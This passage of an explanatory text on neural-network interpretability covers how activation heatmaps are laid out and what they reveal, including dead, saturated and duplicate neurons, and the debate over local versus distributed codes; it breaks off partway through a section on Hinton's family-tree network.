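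They described each neuron by its ten group means, one for each digit, with the neuron's overall average subtracted. These ten numbers are the neuron's profile. They tried six basic ways of arranging the neurons so that those with similar profiles would be close together.

| Method | How it places the neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Along the two directions in which the profiles vary most |
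| t-SNE | Keeps similar profiles close, with less regard for large distances |
| UMAP | Has a similar aim to t-SNE but uses a different calculation |
| Co-activation graph | Links the most similar 7.5% of pairs and pulls linked neurons together |
| Self-organising map | Trains a 12 by 12 grid of reference profiles and gives each neuron the best-matching grid point |
| Particle swarm | Starts at random and moves similar neurons together and dissimilar ones apart, then spreads them out |

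The other five methods each apply the particle swarm's spreading step to the layout from one of the first five. This step does not use the profiles and treats the neurons as particles on a flat surface. Distant particles attract each other, which closes gaps, and very close ones repel each other, which prevents overlaps. After many small moves, the neurons fill a roughly round area at an even density, and most keep their neighbours from the original layout.

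To draw the map for a digit, the software colours each neuron red if its profile entry for that digit is positive, blue if it's negative and white if it's near zero. It then fills the gaps by blending the colours of nearby neurons. Each neuron keeps the same position in all ten maps, so a region that is red for 7s and blue for 0s contains the same neurons in both.

#### Why even density matters

The neurons are spread out because the blending step also colours the gaps between them, and t-SNE layouts often contain wide gaps between groups. Suppose 16 of 128 neurons are strongly active and lie next to a gap that takes up a quarter of the map. These neurons are an eighth of the layer and would cover about 9% of the map on their own. If they also colour half of the gap, the red region grows to about 22%. Krug and colleagues saw this effect in their own t-SNE map, where an enlarged red region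 wrongly made it look as if most neurons were highly active.

Spreading fixes the areas but closes gaps in the original layout, and a gap can indicate that two groups of neurons respond very differently. Drawing a dot for each neuron on top of the blended colours would at least show where the neurons are.

#### Choosing a layout

The researchers first ruled out layouts by eye, looking for round maps with clear regions of similar activity and no holes. The self-organising map did badly because it split groups of similar neurons into separate regions. The six methods that included the spreading step looked best, so the researchers compared them with a baseline that spread neurons out from random positions, computing each layout 100 times.

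They used two kinds of score. One measured how much a map changed when they blurred or shrank it, since a map with smooth regions changes little. The other counted the red and blue regions and measured their size, rating a few large regions above many small ones. The particle swarm with a random start did no better than the baseline. UMAP and t-SNE, each followed by spreading, scored best. Their maps were about equally smooth, but UMAP gave clearer regions. UMAP with spreading also ranked first on every measure for a convolutional network, where t-SNE did less well, so they chose it.

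These scores measure whether the maps look the way the researchers wanted. They don't directly compare distances on the map with differences between profiles. A layout could score well while placing two similar groups at opposite ends of the map. A reader can therefore trust that close neighbours are usually alike, but a long distance is only weak evidence that two profiles differ.

#### Finding mislabelled data

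Krug and colleagues then planted errors in two datasets to see if the maps would reveal them. The first was Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. They trained a network on correct labels, then relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in the test set as trousers. For each label, they drew separate maps for the images the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. The map for misclassified images labelled "trousers" closely resembled the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which pointed to the planted error.

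In the second test, they relabelled 90% of the 0s in the MNIST training set as 1s and trained a network on them along with the rest of the set. On correctly labelled test images, the 0s that this network classified correctly had almost the same maps as the 0s it misclassified. This similarity is harder to interpret, because it also appeared in the first test between trainers and ankle boots, which were correctly labelled but which the network distinguished poorly.

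In both tests, comparing the group profiles as lists of numbers would have found the same resemblances without a map. The researchers computed such similarities and used them to choose the display order of the maps. The map adds a view of which neurons two groups share and where they differ.

They also used the maps to follow training. They computed a layout from the final network and applied it to 1,875 snapshots, one after each batch of images. Regions began to appear after about 20 batches and hardly changed after about 500.

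The paper's abstract says that people can interpret the maps without machine learning expertise, but its conclusion qualifies this. The maps don't show what a region does, so someone has to investigate that separately. The researchers also say that drawing useful conclusions takes practice, especially with complex models, and recommend starting with toy examples. For convolutional networks, they had to reduce each channel to its average, which may represent large channels poorly.

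### Networks trained with a layout

Krug and colleagues arranged neurons after training, but other researchers fix the neurons' positions first and train the network so that neighbours become similar. The oldest well-known example is the self-organising map, which Teuvo Kohonen developed in the 1980s. For each input, the training algorithm finds the neuron whose weights match it best, then shifts the weights of that neuron and its neighbours on the grid towards the input. This produces a map of the data without using labels, so the method can't simply replace ordinary training in a classifier.

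Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added a layout to ordinary training. They suggested that artificial networks are less modular than brains because of permutation symmetry. A long connection in a brain costs energy, space and time, whereas in an artificial network the distance between two neurons has no effect. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position and adds a cost for every connection:

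cost = length of the connection × size of the weight

The algorithm also occasionally swaps two neurons in the same layer if that shortens the connections. The swap doesn't change the network's output because of permutation symmetry. In one experiment, a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 59 split into three visibly separate modules. Removing any one of them cut the network's accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. A neuron's position in these networks reflects its connections, so neighbouring neurons tend to connect to the same places but don't necessarily activate on the same inputs.

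*TopoNets*, by Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), comes closest to training a network so that position in its heatmap is meaningful. It arranges a layer's neurons in a rectangle that is as nearly square as possible, as someone drawing a heatmap would. The 3,072 neurons in each MLP block of GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, form a 48 by 64 grid. Each cell holds a neuron's incoming weights. Training blurs this grid of weights and rewards similarity between the original and the blurred version, which makes neighbouring neurons' weights alike. Neurons with similar weights respond to similar inputs, so a plain grid of activations from such a layer should have regions of similar activation, and people should be able to tell it apart from the grid of an ordinary layer.

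Rathi and colleagues' TopoLM works on activations instead of weights. It arranges each block's 784 units on a 28 by 28 grid and adds a training penalty unless activations are more strongly correlated between nearby units than between distant ones. These units are entries of the blocks' outputs, so the maps don't show individual neurons. Clusters for verbs and nouns appeared, and Moran's I was 0.48, compared with 0.11 in the ordinary model.

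A high clustering score doesn't guarantee useful clusters, though. Rathi and colleagues ran the same test on the model from *Topoformer* (2025), which produces a layout by restricting connections in the attention blocks to nearby units. Its map for verbs and nouns was even smoother, at 0.66, but only about 11% of its units reliably distinguished verbs from nouns. Most of the smooth pattern consisted of preferences too weak to separate from noise.

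#### What the layout costs

| Network | Test | Ordinary training | With a layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | MNIST accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| TopoLM, Rathi and colleagues | Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TopoLM, Rathi and colleagues | Language tasks (GLUE) | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformer, Ranka and colleagues | Accuracy on 100 kinds of object | 61.2% | 59.6% |

How much a layout harms performance depends on the task and on how strongly training enforces the layout. In one of Liu and colleagues' formula-fitting tasks, the error grew about tenfold, although it stayed small. Deb and colleagues reported that a layout reduced an image network's accuracy by 3%, half the loss of an earlier method in a similar set-up, but their strongest setting reduced it by 25%. Their small language models scored close to the ordinary versions on grammar tests.

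Building a layout in during training changes what the network learns, whereas rearranging neurons after training doesn't. Deb and colleagues found that their networks were more robust to the deletion of small weights. It's less clear that single neurons become easier to understand. Ranka and colleagues trained vision transformers with a penalty on weight differences between neighbours, and measured how selectively each unit responded to one kind of object. Average selectivity rose only from 0.234 to 0.236, on a scale where 1 means complete selectivity.

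They did find that the 16 most active units for a class had more influence on the output. Copying their activations from one image to another changed the scores 2.79 times as much as copying those of random units, up from 1.68 times in the ordinary network. Calling these sets of units clusters, as they do, overstates how closely the units are grouped, since they were chosen by activation rather than position and were only about 6% closer together than before.

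Al-Tahan, Deb and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from text and images to sound, applying the TopoNets penalty in *Topographic constraints shape brain-like component structure in auditory models*. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing model to make Topo-Omni, which puts vision, hearing and language on one continuous sheet. Topo-Omni predicted human brain activity about as well as the original model, and they describe its performance on other tasks as competitive. Regions for faces, speech and arithmetic appeared on the sheet, but their preferences were often mild. In the face region, responses to faces and to other things differed by only about a third of a standard deviation, so the label "face region" describes a tendency of the region as a whole.

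### Maps of inputs

Some well-known maps of neural networks look like maps of neurons, but each point is an input or part of one. The t-SNE plots in Selvaraju's slides are an example. They place the rows of the matrix of inputs by neurons, while Krug and colleagues place its columns on a surface.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) built a map that places similar activation vectors close together. They ran a million photographs through an image network and took the activation vector at one random position in each. They used UMAP to reduce the vectors to points on a plane, then divided the plane into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each cell, they generated a small picture that would produce roughly that average. The result looks like a patchwork of animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit.

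Each cell in the atlas stands for a combination of activations that occurs often, not for a single neuron, and one neuron can contribute to cells all over the atlas. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to letters and the combinations to words. The atlas helped them predict mistakes. It suggested that the network used similar features for the stitching on a baseball and for a shark's mouth, and adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale did make the network classify the whale as a great white shark. Across ten such additions, each tried on 1,000 images, about two in five produced the predicted mistake.

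Carter and colleagues warn that an atlas's layout can change a lot with UMAP's settings, and that a badly chosen grid can hide important features in the averages. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) add in *TopoAct* that flattening hundreds of dimensions into two distorts which vectors are neighbours, so a cell may average vectors that weren't close in the original space. They instead group the vectors before flattening and draw the groups as a network, with a line between two groups that share members.

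An atlas also puts similar features in different places for different layers, and Carter and colleagues found atlases of two slightly different models hard to compare. Maps of inputs need no matching between models, because both models can be given the same inputs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used UMAP to map tokens, based on measurements of a model's attention heads instead of its neurons. The maps from four training runs with different random starts had much the same overall shape.

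## Faults a heatmap can reveal

A heatmap can reveal some faults in a layer even if nobody knows what its neurons respond to. The matrix of inputs by neurons is usually best for finding them, because they appear as patterns in whole columns or rows. Most of these faults come from the way training adjusts the weights.

Training measures the network's error on some examples and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. For a weight that connects input x to a neuron with pre-activation z and activation h, one example contributes

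change in weight = −η × g × φ′(z) × x

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size; g is how fast the error grows as h grows; and φ′(z) is the slope of the nonlinearity at z. If that slope is zero, the example doesn't change the weight, however wrong the network's answer was.

### Dead neurons

ReLU has a slope of 1 above zero and 0 below it. A ReLU neuron with a negative pre-activation on every training example therefore doesn't learn from any of them, and researchers call it dead. Its column in the matrix is all zeros. A rectangle showing each neuron's maximum over many inputs can reveal dead neurons, but a rectangle for a single input can't, because healthy neurons also output zero on many inputs. A layout like that of Krug and colleagues would group the dead neurons in one region, since their profiles are identical.

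One oversized update can kill a neuron, for example by making its bias strongly negative. Whether it can recover depends on the layer. The hidden neurons of the digit classifier receive pixels, which training doesn't change, so a dead one stays dead. In a deeper layer, the inputs come from neurons that are still learning, so these inputs may change enough to make the pre-activation positive again. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives a toy example of such a recovery and notes that neurons are often dead at some point in training but rarely throughout.

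Neurons that are almost dead learn slowly. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analysed a simplified model of one ReLU neuron near its best weights. In almost all directions, each training step multiplied the remaining error in the weights by

1 − η × (share of inputs on which the neuron is active)

With a learning rate of 0.01, halving a neuron's remaining error takes about 140 steps if the neuron is active on half of the inputs, and about 1,400 if it is active on 5% of them.

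The usual remedy is a nonlinearity that isn't flat below zero. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. UvA DLC Notebooks' *Tutorial 3 (JAX): Activation Functions* also covers ELU and Swish (also called SiLU). The benefit may be small, though. Douglas and Yu note that in an early study, leaky ReLU performed about the same as ordinary ReLU.

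### Dead or just rare?

A column of zeros doesn't prove that a neuron is dead. If a neuron fires on a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that it stays silent on n randomly chosen ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A neuron that is silent on 1,000 random MNIST digits could still respond to up to about 0.3% of the 60,000 training images, or 180 images, perhaps those with an unusual style of 7.

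This limit applies to one neuron chosen in advance. In a search through a whole layer, some rare detectors will be silent by chance. If all 128 neurons fired on 0.3% of images, about six of them would be silent on any given 1,000. A limit that holds for all 14,336 neurons in a Llama-3.1-8B block at once has to be about 1.2% instead of 0.3%. The inputs also have to be independent and varied. A thousand tokens from one English article provide much less evidence than a thousand random ones, and they can't show whether a neuron responds to French.

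In the digit classifier, a hidden neuron's weights and bias determine whether any image can activate it. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the neuron's pre-activation is highest when every pixel with a positive weight is 1 and every other pixel is 0. That maximum is the bias plus the sum of the positive weights. Some image can activate the neuron exactly when this maximum is positive, although that image may look nothing like a digit.

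The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), counting the units that never activate within one batch of text is a noisy measure because it often marks rare features as dead. The paper's main measure counts a unit as dead only if it stays near zero for 10,000 training steps, or between ten and fifty million tokens. The paper also reports how many of these units become active again in the next 10,000 steps.

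### Dead neurons in language models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for dead neurons in OPT, a family of models with ReLU neurons and 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used more than 20 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, legal texts and computer code. Dead neurons were common in the first half of the network, making up over 70% of some layers in the largest model, but the second half had none. Larger models had more dead neurons. The 350-million-parameter model had none, and it also normalises its activations in a different place from the rest of the family.

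By the formula above, a neuron that never fires on 20 million independent tokens could still fire up to 1.5 times in every ten million. OPT's training text had 180 billion tokens, so such a neuron could have fired about 27,000 times during training. Voita and colleagues accept that some of these neurons may detect very rare patterns. They suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns such as individual words, and that a large model has enough neurons for each pattern to have some of its own. They also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text. These would look dead in a sample of excerpts that left out the beginnings of texts.

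In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) measured three layers in several models with different nonlinearities. GELU is a smooth function similar to SiLU.

| Model | Nonlinearity | Dead in first layer | Dead in middle layer | Dead in last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
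| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Smooth nonlinearities almost never give exactly zero, so for these models they counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. They think SiLU explains the low numbers in the last three rows. This threshold may be part of the reason, because it is harder to meet with SiLU. A sum of −2 gives about −0.05 with GELU and −0.24 with SiLU, so a neuron stuck at that sum would count as dead in Phi-2 and alive in Llama-2.

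Recent models with smooth nonlinearities can still have many dead neurons. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined two models trained with Muon, a popular algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates. They counted a neuron as dead only if both its activations and its share of the weight updates were tiny. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, 5,633 of 524,288 neurons were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. Almost all of the dead neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they are unlikely to be neurons that activate only on one kind of text.

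Muon rebalances the update for a whole weight matrix but can leave some rows with very small updates. A neuron with small gradients then barely changes and contributes little to the output, which keeps its gradients small. This cycle, rather than a slope of exactly zero, causes the neuron death here. Dewulf and colleagues' algorithm, Aurora, gives the rows updates of equal size and prevented neuron death in all their experiments.

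Dead neurons don't always harm performance. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained ReLU models with a penalty on activations, so that most neurons would be zero on any one token and the software could skip them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, over 30% of neurons were silent for whole training steps of about a million tokens. Most deaths happened in the first 1,000 steps. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty. When the researchers mixed a little random noise into the dead neurons' gate weights after every step, almost all of them revived and accuracy was 46.6%. Delaying the penalty also prevented deaths, but left 108 neurons active per token instead of 29, which removed most of the gain in speed.

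### Saturated neurons

Tanh maps any sum to an activation h between −1 and 1, and its slope is 1 − h². At an activation of 0.99 the slope is about 0.02, so the neuron's weights change about a fiftieth as much as they would at an activation of zero. A neuron near either limit is saturated. If it stays near one limit on every input, its column is solid red or solid blue.

In a 2022 lecture, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew a black-and-white heatmap of tanh neurons in a small language model. Each row is an example, each column is a neuron, and a cell is white if the activation is above 0.99 or below −0.99. A neuron whose column is completely white learns almost nothing from any of the examples. But the map leaves out the sign, so the column is white both for a neuron that is always near 1, which only adds a constant to the next layer, and for one that switches between −1 and 1, which still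 separates the inputs into two groups. A red-and-blue heatmap shows the difference.

Saturation at the start of training usually means that the initial weights are too large. *Karpathy Series*, a set of notes on the lecture, recommends scaling down the weights and biases that feed the hidden layer.

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) tracked saturation by recording activations on the same 300 test images at different points in training. Their networks had up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and classified small images of geometric shapes. Some used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the activations in the last hidden layer quickly dropped to almost zero and began to recover only after about 100 passes through the data, while in one with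 five hidden layers they never recovered.

Glorot and Bengio suggest that the lower layers' outputs are useless at first, so training pushes the last hidden layer's activations toward zero, which keeps them from disturbing the network's output. The sigmoid is flat where its output is near zero, so almost no gradient then reaches the lower layers, and they can't become useful. Tanh avoids this problem because it is steepest at zero. However, tanh layers saturated one after another, starting with the first, and Glorot and Bengio couldn't explain why.

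Their remedy was a new rule for the random starting weights. In a layer with n inputs and m neurons, as long as the nonlinearity is roughly linear, the variance of the signal changes by a factor of n × Var(W) on the way forward. The variance of the gradient changes by m × Var(W) on the way back. Both factors should be 1, but they can't be unless n equals m, so the rule is a compromise:

Var(W) = 2 / (n + m)

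The common rule at the time made n × Var(W) equal to 1/3, which would shrink the variance to 1/243 of its original value over five layers of equal width. TensorFlow now uses Glorot and Bengio's rule by default. The rule draws the weights of the digit classifier's first layer from between about −0.081 and 0.081.

### Duplicate neurons

Two identical columns mean that two neurons have the same activations on these inputs. If their incoming and outgoing weights are equal when training starts, their activations and gradients are equal too, so ordinary training never makes them different. Random starting weights prevent this.

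In the extreme case, which Karpathy left as an exercise, every weight and bias starts at zero. According to the lecture description on Upcarta's *building makemore part 3* page, the network trains only partially and ends up performing badly. In the digit classifier, this happens because all the hidden activations are zero, so W₂ gets no gradient, and W₁ gets none either because W₂ is zero. Only the ten output biases learn. They come to reflect how common each digit is, so the network labels every image a 1, the most common digit, and is right on about 11% of the test set.

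After a random start, near-duplicates are more likely than exact copies. They are hard to find by eye, since 128 neurons form 8,128 pairs, so it's better to compute correlations. Singh and Sajjad counted pairs with a correlation above 0.8, ignoring its sign. They found 907,352 such pairs in Phi-2 and 21,644 in Llama-2-7B, where a single layer has about 60 million possible pairs. Ignoring the sign makes sense for gated neurons, because one copy may have its signs reversed. A small sample can mislead here as well, because two rare detectors that each fire once, on the same input, have a correlation of 1.

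Duplicate neurons waste weights but do little other harm. If two neurons always have the same activation h, and their output vectors are w₁ and w₂, together they add h(w₁ + w₂). One neuron with the output vector w₁ + w₂ could replace both.

### Layers that give every input the same output

If all the rows of the matrix are identical, the layer has lost the differences between the inputs. One cause is a collapsed layer, in which every ReLU neuron has a negative pre-activation on every input. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) explains that random starting weights can produce such a layer, which blocks all gradients to earlier layers, and that the risk grows with depth.

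The risk also depends on width. With biases of zero and weights equally likely to be positive or negative, each neuron has a one in two chance of being negative on a given input, so all n neurons in a layer are negative with probability 1/2ⁿ. That is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for 128 neurons but 1/16 for four. In a stack of 50 four-neuron layers, the chance that this happens in at least one layer is 96%. Small networks do have this problem in practice. *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (2023) excluded some types of three- and four-layer networks because they so often started with a constant output.

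Wider layers help prevent collapse, and *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) proposes a way of choosing starting weights that prevents it. Collapse does less damage in a transformer, because a collapsed MLP block adds the same vector to every token and leaves the differences already in the residual stream intact.

Identical rows can also come from a mistake outside the network, such as loading the same image a hundred times. Plotting each layer's matrix, starting with the input, shows where the rows first become identical. If the rows only look identical because of a shared colour scale, subtracting each column's mean makes the differences visible.

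### When a count or a histogram works better

Once a programmer knows which fault to look for, measuring it is often more useful than viewing a heatmap, because a program can count the dead neurons in every layer throughout training, while a person can look at only a few heatmaps. Monitorch's *Activations* describes a tool that records a layer's death rate, the proportion of neurons that output zero on a whole batch. Small batches make this rate too high, because a neuron that is active on 5% of images still has a 19% chance of outputting zero on all 32 images in a batch. The final count should therefore use the whole dataset.

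A histogram is better for detecting saturation, which an average can hide. A tanh layer with a mean activation of zero may have all its activations near zero, or half at −1 and half at 1, and a histogram distinguishes the two. In Glorot and Bengio's histograms, tanh activations at the end of training were mostly near −1, 0 and 1. Softsign is a similar function that flattens more gradually, and its activations clustered around ±0.6 to ±0.8, where the slope is still large enough for learning.

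Dewulf and colleagues drew a grid with one square per neuron, using darker squares for neurons with a smaller share of the weight update. The grid makes the dead neurons easy to notice, but a histogram of the same values would show two separate peaks and make it easier to judge how many neurons are in each.

Heatmaps are most useful for finding faults that nobody thought to count. If a neuron saturates only on 7s, its column shows one solid stretch when the matrix rows are sorted by digit. If the last 32 columns are all zero, the most likely explanation is that the code filled only part of the list.

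## One neuron per concept, or a pattern over many neurons

To interpret a bright cell in the heatmap, a programmer has to know what that neuron responds to, which isn't necessary for finding dead or saturated neurons. Interpretation would be easiest if each neuron stood for one concept.

In a local code, one neuron stands for each concept. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) set out this distinction in *Distributed Representations*, in the form that most later researchers have used.

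Many codes fall in between. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues) classifies codes by the share of things that activate a neuron. If a network represents 1,000 things, a neuron responds to one of them in a local code, about 500 in a fully distributed code, and a small number, perhaps ten, in a sparse code.

Whether a layer's code is local or distributed depends on which set of concepts is being considered. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland give the example of a reading model whose letter layer has one unit for each letter in each position. That layer is local for letters but distributed for words, because "time" activates four units and each of them also responds to other words.

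### Two separate claims

When someone calls a unit "the cat neuron", they may mean that this neuron responds only to cats, or that only this neuron responds to cats. People often merge the two claims, but either can be true without the other, as two codes for a layer of four neurons show:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code A: cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
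| Code A: car | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Code B: cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code B: car | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code B: dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code B: bus | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In code A, each neuron responds to only one concept, but each concept has two neurons. One bright cell is enough to identify a cat, but removing neuron 1 wouldn't remove "cat". In code B, each concept activates only one neuron, but neurons 1 and 2 each respond to two concepts, positively to one and negatively to the other, as gated neurons can. Removing neuron 1 would remove both "cat" and "car".

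The two claims also need different tests. A researcher has to record a neuron on many kinds of input to find out whether it responds only to cats, and has to record the whole layer on cat inputs to find out whether any other neurons respond to them.

### The case for distributed codes

Hinton and his co-authors belonged to a group that modelled the mind with networks of simple units, an approach they called parallel distributed processing. Paul Smolensky, another early member, argued in 1988 that concepts correspond to patterns over many units, while single units represent finer features that may have no everyday name. According to Plaut and McClelland, Smolensky claimed only that it makes no difference to the theory whether single units are interpretable.

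#### Capacity

A layer of 128 neurons that are either on or off has room for 128 concepts in a local code. If each concept is instead a set of five active neurons, the number of possible sets is

(128 × 127 × 126 × 125 × 124) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 264,566,400

or about 265 million. A network couldn't use all of these at once, because many sets share four of their five neurons and a small error could turn one concept into another. Suppose no two concepts may share more than one neuron. The layer contains 8,128 pairs of neurons, each concept uses ten pairs, and no pair can belong to two concepts, so there is room for at most 812. That is far below 265 million but still six times the capacity of the local code.

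Hinton and colleagues made the argument with the position of a dot on a surface. With 100 neurons and a square surface, a local code gives each neuron one zone in a 10 by 10 grid, so a dot that moves straight across produces ten different activation vectors. If each neuron instead covers a randomly placed circle with a radius of a fifth of the square's width, the circles overlap. The dot then passes through about 40 circles and crosses nearly 70 of their edges, and the activation vector changes at every edge. Together the neurons locate the dot about seven times as precisely as the local code does, even though each neuron is less precise.

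In a space with k dimensions, this precision is proportional to n × r^(k−1), where n is the number of neurons and r the radius of their zones. With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as precise. The advantage disappears when several dots are close together, because the same neurons then respond to all of them.

A local code seems most useful where similar things need unrelated outputs, as with the spellings of words and their meanings. Hinton and colleagues calculated that a distributed code can handle this case too. In their example, each neuron responds to w different words, and each word activates u neurons. A neuron supports every feature of meaning that belongs to any of its words, and a feature becomes active only if all u neurons support it. A feature that doesn't belong to the word gets through with probability

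(1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where p is the share of words that have the feature. If p is 1%, w is 160 and u is 40, this probability is about 0.012%, and the layer handles four times as many words as it has neurons. The code isn't free of errors, though. With 1,000 possible features, about one word in nine would pick up a wrong one, unless connections between the features suppressed it.

Capacity is also the concern behind superposition, the hypothesis that language models store more features than they have neurons. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives superposition as the reason single neurons in these models are so rarely interpretable.

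#### Generalisation

In a distributed code, learning a fact about one thing also changes the network's output for similar things. Hinton and colleagues use the example of learning that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 are active for chimpanzees, and neurons 1, 2 and 4 for gorillas. Training on the new fact raises the weight from each active neuron to a "likes onions" output by 0.1. The output rises by 0.3 for chimpanzees and by 0.2 for gorillas, although no training example mentioned gorillas.

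Gibbons and orangutans also activate neurons 1 and 2. If the network then learns that they don't like onions, the weights from those two neurons fall again. The weight from neuron 3, which distinguishes chimpanzees from the other apes, still stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions.

In a local code, the same training would change only the chimpanzee neuron's weights. A designer can add generalisation by letting each neuron partly activate the neurons for similar concepts. But then every concept activates many neurons, and Hinton and colleagues concede that such a system is hard to distinguish from a distributed one.

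The argument holds only if similar things have similar patterns. If the patterns were random, any overlap would spread facts about chimpanzees to unrelated things.

#### Damage

Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network to turn 20 three-letter words into "meanings", which were random sets of features. The network had 20 units between the letters and the features, and each unit helped represent many words. The trained network was right 99.9% of the time. After the researchers removed one of the 20 units, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words. In 83 of these errors, the output was exactly the meaning of another word.

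A local code would also have fitted into those 20 units, with one unit per word. Removing a unit would then have erased one word, an error rate of 5% instead of 1.4%. But a local code with a spare neuron for every word, like code A in the table, would have lost no words, so distributed codes tolerate damage better only when neurons are scarce.

### The case for local codes

Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that a local code is easy to read. A person needs to look at only one cell of the heatmap, and a later layer needs only one large weight to respond to the concept.

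Using one neuron per concept also keeps concepts distinguishable when several are active at once. Suppose four neurons instead represent cat as 1100, dog as 0011, car as 1010 and bus as 0101. A cat and a dog together activate all four neurons, and so do a car and a bus, so the later layers receive the same input for both scenes. With one neuron per concept, the first scene would activate the cat and dog neurons, and the second would activate the car and bus neurons.

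The third advantage of a local code is that learning a new fact about chimpanzees doesn't change the gorilla neuron's weights. In a distributed code, the overlap that carries knowledge from chimpanzees to gorillas also carries mistakes, and training on new facts can damage old ones that depend on the same weights.

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued in 1972 that the brain uses something close to a local code. In a passage that Waydo and colleagues quote, he wrote that few neurons are active at the upper levels of the brain's hierarchy, and that "each of these says a lot when it is active". This is a sparse code, which uses as few active neurons as possible but not necessarily just one.

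*Connectionist modelling in psychology* (Page, 2000) defends local codes in models of the mind and stresses that such models can also contain distributed codes. Page calls a model local for words if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds to it more strongly than to any other word. This definition allows spare units and weaker responses to similar words, so it doesn't require the strict form of either claim.

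These weaker responses make local codes hard to rule out. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee recorded 14 face-sensitive neurons in monkeys and concluded that the code was distributed, because the number of faces they could tell apart grew exponentially with the number of neurons they used. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, reproduced this exponential growth in a simulated network with a local code. A neuron for Page's great-aunt would respond fairly strongly to Page's grandmother, who looked similar, and weakly to a wrestler who didn't. Neurons for other people therefore help to identify a face, so recording more of them lets a researcher distinguish more faces.

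#### Bowers against Plaut and McClelland

Bowers (2009) argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* that recordings from brains are compatible with local codes, because a neuron can respond to things it doesn't code for. In a model of reading, the unit for "blue" also responds a little to "blur", but it codes only for "blue".

Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 that this distinction concerns where a network stores its knowledge. If removing one unit makes a word unrecognisable, the knowledge of that word is local, but recordings of activity can't show this. They also pointed out that no experiment can prove a neuron responds to only one thing, because nobody can test everything. In one study that Bowers cited, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face in a set of 27, but might also have responded to many faces outside the set.

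Their main objection was that "one thing" has no clear meaning. People recognise a slice of toast they've never seen before, so they can't already have a neuron for that slice. A neuron for toast in general would respond the same way to buttered and burnt slices, although the difference sometimes matters. Adding neurons for particular kinds of toast would still leave differences within each kind unrepresented. If the neurons for all previously seen slices contribute together instead, the knowledge is spread over many neurons and the code is no longer local.

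In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers argues that the grandmother cell theory is about familiar items, and says that nobody ever proposed neurons for new faces or unfamiliar words. This answers the objection about a new slice of toast but leaves open which categories are supposed to have a neuron.

Plaut and McClelland expect the number of active neurons to depend on the task. They expect more to be active when similar inputs need similar outputs, and fewer when similar inputs need different outputs, as in recognising faces. In an earlier reply to Page, *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, they argued that researchers should train a network and see what representations it learns, rather than choose them in advance.

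### Hinton's family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, had already done this with two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people arranged in the same way. Given a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", the network had to activate the outputs for the right people, here Margaret and Jennifer. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 such facts in the trees.

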